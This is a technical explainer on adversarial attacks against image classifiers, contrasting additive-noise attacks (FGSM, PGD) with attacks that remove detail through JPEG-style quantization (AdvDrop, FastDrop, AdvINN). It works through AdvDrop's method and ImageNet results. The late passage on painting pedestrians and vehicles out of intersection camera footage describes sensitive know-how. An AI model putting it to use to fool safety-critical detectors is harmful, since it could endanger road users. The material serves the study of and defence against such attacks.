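# Adversarial images made by removing information, and how defences built for added noise cope with them

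## Adversarial examples, image frequencies and lossy compression

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint calculated pattern to a picture of a panda, and the neural network GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. Szegedy and other co-authors had first reported the effect in an earlier paper. Most attacks published since then also add a pattern, but a smaller group removes detail from the photograph, much as saving a JPEG at low quality does. Understanding either kind requires knowing how an attacker searches for a harmful change and how image compression separates coarse detail from fine.

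### Classifiers and their attackers

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a label. Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 such numbers. The classifier's neural network multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers. It ends with a probability for every class, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

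Training sets the network's weights using a loss function, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels to find which pixel changes would raise the loss.

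An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and on some datasets much harder. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in many of these experiments, has a thousand classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of terrier for a similar one. A success rate (the share of test images on which the attack produces the intended error) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted.

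Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients through it. In a decision-based attack, the attacker can only submit images repeatedly and read the label the model gives each one. Small changes to an image usually leave its label the same, so most queries don't show which direction is promising. In some other attacks, the attacker can see the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

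An attacker without gradients can also build an adversarial example on a network they own and then try it on the network they want to fool. An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same example. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes much of the recent interest in transfer to its use against models that an attacker cannot inspect. According to an older survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), untargeted examples transfer easily between models of the same general type, whereas targeted ones tend not to produce the label the attacker chose.

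### Adding a disturbance within a limit

An additive attack searches for a disturbance $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss with $y$ replaced by the chosen wrong label.

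The double bars stand for a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole disturbance. Nearly all of this literature uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm or the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one number in the image, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting every one of the 150,528 numbers by 8/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12, while changing a single number from 0 to 1 makes both norms equal 1.

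The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the problem crudely in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. The attacker then clips any values outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The targeted version uses the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that FGSM is designed for speed and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so its output isn't necessarily the smallest change that would succeed.

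Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change has such a large effect. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. With the panda's $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 and an illustrative average weight of 0.01, the total over 150,528 inputs moves by about 10.5, although each pixel value changes by less than two levels out of 255. Random noise of the same size changes the total much less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

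"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. This $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the brightness range, far more than the 0.007 used for the panda, but people can still read the digits easily because they are close to pure black and white. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore affect legibility differently on different kinds of image.

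Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

After each step of size $\alpha$, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back into the permitted region around the original. The attacker usually starts from a random point in that region and may restart several times, keeping the best result. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

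PGD owes much of its standing to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs found many different disturbances, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD within the same limit. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that gradient methods might miss some isolated, much worse disturbance.

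Mądry and colleagues fix a set of allowed disturbances, then train the network to keep its loss low on the worst of them. If the training succeeds completely, no disturbance in the set will fool the network, but this guarantee doesn't extend to disturbances outside the set. The researchers used an $\ell_\infty$ limit and named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for later research.

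### A distance closer to human judgment

Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Blur, the standard example, can look drastic and still have a small $\ell_2$ norm, because most pixels in a photograph resemble their neighbours and averaging them changes each one only a little.

Many papers on adversarial images therefore also report LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it by feeding both images to an already trained network and comparing the network's internal activations:

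$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

At each layer $l$, an image produces a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, with a list of activations at each. The method scales every list to unit length (marked by hats), subtracts one image's lists from the other's, multiplies each channel of the difference by a weight $w_l$, and sums the squares. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. Identical images score 0, and a lower score means a closer match.

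To test whether such distances track perception, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments on small image patches. In the main task, a person saw an original and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. Three networks trained only to classify images matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for $\ell_2$. Random guessing would score 50%, and people agreed with one another 74% of the time, so the improvement over $\ell_2$ is meaningful, though the networks are still a rough measure of perception.

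The choice of measure affects how damaging an attack that removes detail appears to be. Zhang and colleagues found network-based distances more sensitive to blur than SSIM, an older similarity score. Discarding fine detail resembles blurring, so $\ell_2$ is likely to understate the visible damage, and LPIPS should catch more of it. However, LPIPS relies on a neural network, which is awkward here because the images are made to mislead neural networks.

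### An image block as a sum of waves

*Digital compression and coding of continuous-tone still images* (1992) specifies JPEG compression. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, produced it jointly with the standards body ISO.

The encoder cuts each colour channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the numbers centre on zero. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, or DCT. For a block with pixel values $s_{yx}$, the transform computes 64 frequency coefficients:

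$$S_{vu}=\tfrac14\, C_u C_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $C_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and every other $C$ equals 1. Each coefficient says how much of one wave pattern the block contains. The index $u$ counts half-waves from left to right and $v$ counts them from top to bottom. The pattern for $u=v=0$ is flat, and its coefficient is eight times the block's average value. A uniform block of brightness 148, which becomes 20 after the subtraction, has a first coefficient of 160 and 63 zeros. At the other extreme, $u=v=7$ gives a fine checkerboard that flips sign at every pixel.

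The DCT itself loses no information. It turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, and the inverse transform adds the wave patterns back together to recover the original block, up to the precision of the arithmetic. The DCT also preserves $\ell_2$ distance, so the squared differences between two blocks add up to the same total in coefficients as in pixels. But it concentrates the content of a typical block in a few sizeable low-frequency coefficients and leaves many high-frequency ones near zero, because brightness in a photograph mostly varies slowly from one pixel to the next.

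### Where JPEG loses information

The loss comes when the encoder rounds the coefficients, a process called quantization. It divides each coefficient by a quantization step $Q_{vu}$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies back:

$$Sq_{vu}=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right),\qquad R_{vu}=Sq_{vu}\times Q_{vu}$$

The 64 steps together form the quantization table. ITU lets each frequency have its own step, so an encoder can store coarse patterns accurately and fine ones sloppily, in keeping with what the eye notices. After rounding, the encoder packs the whole numbers into a compact file, and that packing is fully reversible. (Most encoders also shrink the colour channels before the transform, which loses some colour detail, and the decoder finally rounds its pixels to whole values. The main loss is still the rounding of coefficients.)

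If a coefficient is 37 and the quantization step is 20, dividing gives 1.85, which rounds to 2, and the decoder restores 40. This error of 3 changes each pixel in the block by at most three quarters of a brightness level, because the coefficient's pattern contributes at most a quarter of the coefficient to any pixel. Quantization discards precision, which can make a coefficient larger, as here, or smaller.

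Now let the coefficient be any whole number from −49 to 49. At step 1 all 99 values survive. At step 20 only five do:

| Original coefficient | Stored number | Restored coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −49 to −31 | −2 | −40 |
| −29 to −11 | −1 | −20 |
| −9 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 29 | 1 | 20 |
| 31 to 49 | 2 | 40 |

(Values exactly halfway between two multiples of the step, ±10 and ±30, round up or down depending on the convention.) Both 31 and 49 are stored as 2, so the decoder cannot recover which one the encoder started from. Storing a coefficient takes at most $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ bits on average with 99 possible values, and at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits with five. Coefficients would need that many bits only if all values were equally common. Real coefficients cluster around zero and need fewer. At high frequencies, most of them fall into the middle row of the table and become zero.

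JPEG quantization tables are designed to discard detail that people are unlikely to notice. An attacker can instead choose to remove unnoticeable detail that a network relies on. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this by searching over the quantization table, enlarging its steps until the network misclassifies the coarsened image. FastDrop (2022) deletes frequency coefficients and needs only the label that the model returns. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvINN, which both removes and adds information by exchanging detail between the photograph and a second image that carries features of the wrong class.

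## How removing information differs from adding noise

Subtraction can't be what separates the two kinds of attack, because any altered image $x'$ equals the original plus a difference:

$$x' = x + (x' - x)$$

Deleting a wave pattern from a photograph is the same as adding its negative. Duan and colleagues write an additive attack as $x' = x + \delta$ and AdvDrop as $x' = x - \delta$, but they caution that the signs don't mean ordinary addition and subtraction. The signs indicate whether the attacker created $\delta$ or found it in the photograph. An additive attack can also remove detail. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, PGD can cancel any texture fainter than that.

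### The images an attacker can reach

The real difference lies in the set of images that an attacker can make from a given photograph. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, describe an attack by a transformation $T$ and a set $P$ of allowed parameters, which should leave the meaning of the picture unchanged. The attacker solves

$$\max_{p\in P} L(\theta,\,T(x,p),\,y)$$

and the reachable set is every image $T(x,p)$ with $p$ in $P$. For an additive attack, $T(x,p)=x+p$ and $P$ contains every disturbance within the norm limit. For AdvDrop, $p$ is a quantization table, and for FastDrop it is a list of frequencies to delete.

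Nan and colleagues accept that anyone can rewrite such a transformation as an added difference, but they object that the difference may be very large. If an attacker shifts a photograph of a finely striped shirt sideways by one stripe, many pixels go from black to white, although a person sees the same shirt. A norm limit large enough to include that change would also include pictures of other things.

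The set of images an additive attack can reach has the same size and shape around every photograph, apart from clipping at black and white. It is also symmetric, since an attacker who may add a pattern may also subtract it. The set a removal attack can reach depends on the photograph, because a picture of gravel has plenty of detail to delete and a uniform grey picture has none.

*A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* (Mou, Zheng and colleagues) argues that FastDrop needs few queries because the search space for dropping information is finite. Finiteness alone doesn't explain much, because digital images have whole-number pixel values and every attack on them has a finite search space. But FastDrop's space is far smaller than that of an additive attack. FastDrop divides the frequencies of a 224 × 224 image into 112 rings and keeps or deletes each one, which gives $2^{112}$ combinations, or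 about $5\times10^{33}$. An additive attack that may move each of 150,528 values by up to 8 levels has $17^{150528}$ combinations, a number with about 185,000 digits. Deletion also has an end point, since nothing remains after the last ring is removed.

AdvINN is a less clear case. Chen and colleagues write its output as $x' = x - \sigma + \delta$, where $\sigma$ is what the photograph loses and $\delta$ is what it gains from the second image. Adding the same pattern to both $\sigma$ and $\delta$ leaves $x'$ unchanged, so $x$ and $x'$ alone don't determine how much AdvINN removed and how much it added. AdvINN also has to keep the change to every pixel within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, 8/255 in its main tests. Its search method is different, but an additive attack with the same limit could have produced any image that AdvINN produces.

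### How far rounding can move a coefficient

Let $R$ be the result when AdvDrop rounds a coefficient $c$ with a step of $q$. Neighbouring multiples are $q$ apart, so the nearest one is never more than $q/2$ away. Zero is also a multiple of $q$, so the nearest multiple is at least as close to $c$ as zero is. Together these facts give

$$|R-c|\;\le\;\min\!\left(|c|,\;\tfrac{q}{2}\right)$$

The attacker chooses the step $q$, but the size of each coefficient, $|c|$, depends on the photograph. No matter how large the step is, it cannot change a coefficient by more than $|c|$, so a coefficient close to zero can change only slightly.

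The DCT preserves $\ell_2$ distance, and the 63 coefficients other than the flat one hold the block's variation around its average brightness. Rounding a coefficient changes it by at most its own size, so rounding these 63 can change the pixels by no more, in root-mean-square terms, than the standard deviation of the block's pixel values. In a patch of sky where that standard deviation is half a brightness level, rounding them changes an 8×8 block by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 4 brightness levels. An additive attack with a limit of 8 levels per pixel can add a checkerboard with an $\ell_2$ norm of 64 to the same block, sixteen times as much.

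In a busy block, however, rounding can change the pixels more than the additive attack does. If every step is 20 and all the coefficients are large, the root-mean-square change can reach 10 levels, compared with 8 for the additive attack. A norm-based guarantee that covers the additive attack therefore may not cover the rounded image.

The flat coefficient is an exception, because it is usually large even in smooth regions. It is eight times the block's average, so a step of 100 rounds that average to values 12.5 levels apart. Two neighbouring patches of sky with almost the same brightness can round to different values, leaving a visible edge between them. Chen and colleagues report visible artifacts in AdvDrop's images and attribute them to the division into blocks.

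Their measurements on ImageNet also fit the idea that removal concentrates its changes. AdvDrop's largest change to a pixel value was 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.04 for PGD, but its $\ell_2$ figure was much lower, at 18.47 against 64.42. (Those $\ell_2$ figures can't be plain straight-line distances on that scale. For a 224 × 224 image, changes of at most 0.04 add up to a distance of about 16 at most. Only their order is informative.)

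Duan and colleagues saw something similar when they mapped where AdvDrop discards detail. In a photograph of a penguin, the network relied mostly on the head, while AdvDrop discarded detail mostly from the body, with its richly textured plumage. They show only a couple of such pictures, so this is more an illustration than a test. Given the bound, a simple explanation is that the body had more detail to lose.

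### Coarsening can strengthen detail

With a step of 10, rounding does three different things to three coefficients:

| Original | Restored | Change | Contribution to energy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 16 → 0 |
| 23 | 20 | −3 | 529 → 400 |
| 7 | 10 | +3 | 49 → 100 |

Energy means the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficient of 7 gains energy, so its wave pattern becomes more visible, but deleting a coefficient $c$ always lowers the energy by $c^2$. Rounding also deletes a coefficient once the step exceeds $2|c|$.

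An attacker who chooses the step $q$ has more freedom than the word "coarsening" suggests, because rounding can enlarge a coefficient as well as shrink it. Whenever $q$ lies between $\tfrac23|c|$ and $2|c|$, the multiple of $q$ nearest to $|c|$ is $q$. The attacker can therefore turn a coefficient of 23 into any whole number from 16 to 45 by using that number as the step. At the top of this range the coefficient almost doubles and its energy almost quadruples, so the change to that one coefficient in one block can hardly be called removal.

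Sharing the step across blocks limits this freedom. In JPEG, one table serves every block of a colour channel, and a 224 × 224 channel has 784 blocks. A step of 45 raises a coefficient of 23 to 45, but it also sets that frequency to zero in every block where its magnitude is below 22.5. Most photographs have many such blocks, so the attacker can strengthen a pattern in a few places only by removing it from others.

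Whether an operation removes anything also depends on how the image is described. *Exploiting the Sensitivity of $L_2$ Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020) treats randomly erasing pixels as equivalent to adding random noise. The equivalence makes sense when the image is described by its frequencies. A uniform grey block has at most one non-zero frequency coefficient. Erasing its corner pixel by setting it to black makes all 64 coefficients non-zero, because a sharp dot contains every wave pattern. The erasure therefore removes a pixel value but adds detail at every frequency. AdvDrop and FastDrop are removal attacks in the frequency description, which is a reasonable choice because it separates coarse content from fine detail.

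### Lost information and what could restore it

Rounding loses information because many originals can lead to the same result. If a defender learned the exact disturbance $\delta$ in an additive attack, they could subtract it to recover the photograph, except where clipping changed the pixel values. Learning AdvDrop's exact quantization table wouldn't let them do the same, because the table doesn't record each coefficient's value before rounding.

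*What's in the Image?* (Bahat and Michaeli, 2020) describes the possible originals as filling a box with one dimension per coefficient, since each coefficient can differ from its stored value by at most half a step. With all 64 steps at 10, the box for an 8×8 block has a volume of $10^{64}$ and contains roughly that many blocks with whole-number pixel values. Almost all of them look like static, so picking a believable photograph from the box requires some idea of what photographs usually look like.

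*On learning optimized reaction diffusion processes for effective image restoration* (2015) combines the same box with a statistical model of natural images. Bahat and Michaeli trained a network on 1.15 million ImageNet photographs to choose realistic images from inside the box. In one example, the hour on a digital clock was 2, but after heavy compression several decoders restored the picture so that it appeared to be 7. Bahat and Michaeli's network produced believable versions with each digit, both of which would compress to exactly the same file. A model of natural images narrows the choice, but it can't determine which of two equally natural images the camera recorded.

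The same need appears in Nan and colleagues' method for undoing an attack when the defender knows the type of transformation but not its parameters. It searches for an original and a set of parameters that together score well on three terms:

$$\log p(x)+\log p(p)+\log p(x'\mid x,p)$$

The last term rewards agreement with the image received, and the middle term favours mild parameters. Only $p(x)$ measures how much each original in the box looks like a photograph. The method approximates $p(x)$ with a diffusion model, a network that learns what images look like by removing noise from them.

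In practice, the contrast with additive attacks is weaker than this suggests, because a defender rarely knows the added noise $\delta$ either. If the defender has only the attacked image and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the original could be anywhere in a box with sides of $2\varepsilon$ around that image. Defenders against either kind of attack therefore have to guess the original, and they need assumptions about photographs to guess well.

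### Discarding detail still leaves a message

A removal attack can also add information to an image. Someone who may only cross out words on a newspaper page can still leave a sentence that the journalist never wrote. Likewise, an attacker who uses the network's gradients to choose what to discard leaves traces of that network in the image.

AdvDrop's targeted attacks show this most clearly. With each step limited to about 20, Duan and colleagues got the network to output a label chosen in advance from the 999 wrong ones 97.20% of the time. If discarding detail merely confused the network, its wrong label would rarely match the chosen one. A table of 64 steps, each a whole number from 1 to 20, can hold about 277 bits, and naming one of 999 labels takes just under 10, so the table has more than enough capacity to encode the target.

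Chen and colleagues are more doubtful. They say that dropping information has limited success in targeted attacks, and that it is hard to raise the network's confidence in the wrong label when the image can only lose detail. Their own ImageNet test doesn't support the first claim, since AdvDrop reached the target label every time. The second may still hold, because a success rate doesn't measure the network's confidence.

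### File size as a measure of removal

Duan and colleagues offer file size as evidence that AdvDrop removes information. Two of their example files shrank by 15% and 7%. At the loosest setting, which allows steps of up to about 100, files shrank by 36.32% on average, while PGD made files larger. File size is sensible evidence for ordinary photographs saved in the same format, because rounding coefficients makes an image more repetitive and so easier to compress.

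File size measures how predictable an image is to a particular encoder, not how much information it holds about the scene. Rounding 7 up to 10 helps shorten a file because fewer distinct values remain, even though it strengthens the pattern. Random noise lengthens a file without adding information about the scene. Replacing a photograph of a forest with one of a clear sky would also save space, but it wouldn't be a removal attack on the forest image.

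Removing information can make an image file larger. A drawing with a sharp black edge on white has only two brightness values, so a lossless format such as PNG stores it very compactly. Deleting the high frequencies breaks the edge up into faint ripples with many shades of grey, which take more space to store. File size is therefore not a reliable test of whether information has been removed.

File size is also a poor guide to visible damage. Duan and colleagues found that AdvDrop changed file sizes by a larger proportion than PGD did, yet its images scored closer to the originals on LPIPS. File size may not reveal an attack either, although Chen and colleagues call the growth caused by additive attacks suspicious. A defender usually has no original file for comparison, and ordinary photographs vary widely in size.

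### Where the family ends

Blur attacks only partly count as removing information. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to one, the blur can't strengthen any frequency, so it only removes detail. But Nan and colleagues define their blur attack with a general grid of weights, and a grid with negative weights can sharpen an image. Blurring is also easier to reverse than rounding. A defender who knows the weights can restore every frequency that the blur weakened but didn't erase, as far as the precision of the stored pixels allows. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attacks based on motion blur and smoothing also lose detail, but distinguish them from AdvDrop by their purpose. Purpose doesn't affect which images an attack can produce, so these attacks are at least closely related to AdvDrop.

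Whether an attack that misuses a denoising program only removes information depends on the denoiser. A simple smoothing filter only weakens fine detail, but a neural network denoiser may also add texture typical of its training images.

A removal attack has to lose detail without letting the attacker add whatever new content they like. Pasting a patch over part of a photograph doesn't qualify. The patch destroys everything underneath, so many different originals would give the same result, but the attacker can draw anything on it. Even AdvDrop gives the attacker a little of this freedom, because its steps are adjustable.

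The picture must also remain readable. Duan and colleagues observe that if AdvDrop keeps discarding detail, the image ends up close to a single flat colour. A person couldn't recognise the original object in such an image either, so any attack with no limit on how much it removes can easily reach a high untargeted success rate. Mou and colleagues found that a very small number of images kept their label even after FastDrop had deleted everything. One likely reason is that the network must give a blank image some label, and a few photographs already had that one. A removal attack's success rate therefore means little without a measure of distortion.

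Painting an object out of a video falls outside the family for the same reason. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) attacked footage from fixed cameras at an intersection in South Carolina. Their program locates a pedestrian or vehicle, finds the most recent frame in which that spot was empty, and copies the empty patch over the object, blending the edges. This reduced the number of objects a standard detector found by up to 97.59%. The altered frames still scored above 0.996 out of 1 on SSIM, the older similarity score, presumably because most of each frame was untouched.

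Hasan and colleagues contrast this with the usual adversarial attack, in which a person can still see the object. Here they expect human viewers of the video to miss the pedestrian too. A person standing at the crossing would see the pedestrian, but the detector receives only the altered frame, and its output is correct for that frame. The attack could be more dangerous than an adversarial example, since a system that relies on the camera might signal to approaching cars that the crossing is clear. The defender has to discover that someone forged the video, so making the detector more robust wouldn't help. The tamper-detection models the researchers tried had limited success at distinguishing altered frames from authentic ones.

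## Experiments with full access to the attacked network

AdvDrop and AdvINN are white-box attacks. Each processes a photograph, feeds the result to the classifier, and uses gradients to adjust the processing until the classifier gives the wrong label. AdvDrop adjusts the quantization steps of a JPEG-like compressor, while AdvINN adjusts a small neural network that mixes the photograph with a second image.

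### AdvDrop's search over quantization steps

Duan and colleagues leave the photograph alone and search for a quantization table $q$ that solves

$$\min_q\; L_{adv}(x',y),\qquad x'=D^{-1}\big(Q(D(x),\,q)\big),\qquad \|q-q_{init}\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is JPEG's block-by-block DCT, $Q$ is the rounding, and $D^{-1}$ turns the rounded coefficients back into pixels. The classifier labels the result, and the gradient of the loss runs back through all these operations to the table.

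The loss depends on the kind of attack:

$$L_{adv}=\begin{cases}\log p_y(x') & \text{untargeted}\\ -\log p_t(x') & \text{targeted}\end{cases}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label and $p_t$ the probability it gives the chosen wrong one. Neither version includes a penalty for visible damage. The limit on the table is all that keeps the picture close to the original.

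The search starts with every step at 1, which rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number. This moves a coefficient by at most half a unit, so the first image has a root-mean-square difference from the photograph of at most half a brightness level. The search then enlarges the steps.

The $\varepsilon$ in this formula limits quantization steps, so it isn't comparable with the $\varepsilon$ of FGSM or PGD, which limits changes to pixels. An $\varepsilon$ of 20 allows whole-number steps from 1 to 20. (Read literally, the formula would also allow zero and negative steps. A spacing can't be zero or negative, so any working implementation has to exclude them.)

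The researchers chose 8×8 blocks partly to save computation and partly to limit visible distortion. Pixels in a larger block have less in common, so quantization distorts the picture more.

### A smooth stand-in for rounding

Rounding makes gradient-based search difficult because small changes in the input usually leave the output unchanged. A coefficient of 3 with a step of 10 rounds to 0, and still rounds to 0 if the step becomes 10.1 or 11. The gradient for that coefficient is therefore zero, as it is for many high-frequency coefficients.

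Coefficients that don't round to zero cause a different problem. A coefficient stored as the whole number $n$ is restored as $nq$, so its gradient with respect to the step size $q$ is $n$. For example, a coefficient of 23 at a step size of 1 has a gradient of 23. This rate holds only until the step size reaches about 1.02, when the stored number drops to 22. AdvDrop changes step sizes by whole numbers, so the next step size is 2, where the coefficient is restored as 22 or 24 instead of the 46 expected from the gradient.

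Duan and colleagues replace the staircase during the search with a smooth curve, which they adapted from a method for compressing neural networks. Let $u=c/q$ be the coefficient divided by its step. The curve, as it appears in the code that Duan and colleagues released, is

$$h_\alpha(u)=\lfloor u\rfloor+\frac12\left(1+\frac{\tanh\big((u-\lfloor u\rfloor-\tfrac12)\,k\big)}{1-\alpha}\right),\qquad k=\log\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

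and the restored coefficient is $q\,h_\alpha(u)$. The symbol $\lfloor u\rfloor$ means the largest whole number not above $u$, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ stretches each S so that it begins exactly at one whole number and ends exactly at the next, which makes the curve continuous.

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how steep each S is. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line and the coefficient barely changes. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, the curve is almost a staircase. A coefficient of 23 with a step of 10 should round to 20, and the smooth version approaches that value as $\alpha$ shrinks:

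| $\alpha$ | Restored value |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.42 |
| 0.01 | 21.03 |
| 0.0001 | 20.19 |
| 0.000001 | 20.03 |

The smooth version also gives a useful gradient for the coefficient of 3. At $\alpha=0.2$, a step of 10 restores it to 2.42 and a step of 11 to 2.33, so the gradient shows that a larger step removes more of the detail.

AdvDrop lowers $\alpha$ linearly during the search. Early on, the gradients are informative but the image isn't properly quantized. By the end, the curve nearly matches real rounding, so the image is almost what a real quantizer would produce. Starting with a very small $\alpha$ would bring back the staircase problem, because the curve would be nearly flat between its sharp rises.

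The formula printed in the paper wrongly has $\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ in place of $1/(1-\alpha)$. The logarithm goes to zero as $\alpha$ does, so the tanh term would vanish. With a step of 10, every coefficient between 20 and 30 would then end up near 25 instead of near 20 or 30. The released code has the correct formula.

An ablation, in which the researchers swapped one component and kept the rest of the attack, shows how much the curve matters:

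| Rounding used during the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 5.00 ± 0.98% |
| Shin and Song's smooth version | 65.20 ± 2.13% |
| AdvDrop's tanh version | 97.20 ± 0.37% |

The last figure equals AdvDrop's targeted success rate at $\varepsilon=20$, so the comparison was presumably targeted. Shin and Song designed their version to make adversarial images that survive JPEG compression. It rounds a number and then adds the cube of the rounding error. The resulting curve climbs only a quarter of a unit between one halfway point and the next, where it jumps the remaining three quarters. The gradient doesn't reflect that jump, whereas the tanh curve climbs the whole unit without one. This may explain the gap between 65% and 97%, although Duan and colleagues don't test it.

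Every row of results used the same photographs, network and permitted tables. Harmful tables existed for nearly all the images, but the search with ordinary rounding had poor gradients and succeeded on only 5%. A low success rate for a removal attack can therefore reflect a bad search.

### How the table moves

After each gradient computation, AdvDrop changes every entry of the table by exactly 1, which keeps the steps whole numbers. The printed rule is

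$$q' = q+\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_q L_{adv}(x',y)\big)$$

The plus sign in the printed rule is a mistake if the loss is the one defined above, which Duan and colleagues set out to minimise. An untargeted attack that followed the printed rule would make the network more confident in the correct label. The update line in their code subtracts instead, as minimisation requires.

Changing the table by 1 at a time also limits how large its steps can get. The researchers ran untargeted attacks for 50 updates, so a step that starts at 1 can't exceed 51. Limits of 60 and 100 should therefore give the same results, because the step never reaches either one. They reported 99.85% and 100.00%, a difference of three images in 2,000. This could be variation between runs, or the experiments may have used larger starting steps or faster updates than the formulas describe.

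The number of tables is less clear. The paper's formulas use a single symbol $q$, which could mean one table for the whole image or one for each block. The released code updates a collection of tables, `q_tables[k]`, one after another. That line alone would fit JPEG's usual arrangement of one table per colour channel, but it would also fit an arrangement where each channel's entry holds separate steps for every block.

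AdvDrop would be quite a different attack under each arrangement. The attacker controls 192 numbers if there is one table per colour channel, but as many numbers as a 224 × 224 image has pixel values if there is one per block in each channel. Separate tables for each block would also let the attacker strengthen a wave pattern in one block without erasing it from others, which weakens the case for calling the attack pure removal.

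Separate tables seem likelier than a shared one. Duan and colleagues say they chose the DCT because it let them select both what to drop and where. A shared table gives the attacker no direct control over where, since the same steps apply everywhere and the loss in each region depends only on that region's contents. The paper's maps of the dropped detail don't show which kind was used, because even a shared table would remove more from a penguin's textured plumage than from a smooth background.

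### Success on ImageNet

For the main test, Duan and colleagues randomly picked 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, had labelled correctly. They then attacked ResNet50 using three different limits on the quantization table.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ on the table | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.20 ± 0.37% | 98.55 ± 0.26% |
| 60 | 99.45 ± 0.16% | 99.85 ± 0.08% |
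| 100 | 99.95 ± 0.05% | 100.00 ± 0.00% |

At the strictest limit, the targeted attack failed on about 56 of the 2,000 images. With a looser limit of 100, it failed on about one.

Targeted attacks needed many more updates, and the researchers allowed them 500 instead of 50. To exceed a 99% targeted success rate, AdvDrop took an average of 496 updates with a limit of 20 and 61 with a limit of 100. The figure of 496 must describe particular batches, because the overall rate with a limit of 20 never reached 99%. Under the printed rule, 61 updates can raise a step to 62 at most, so a typical run with a limit of 100 should stop well below that limit.

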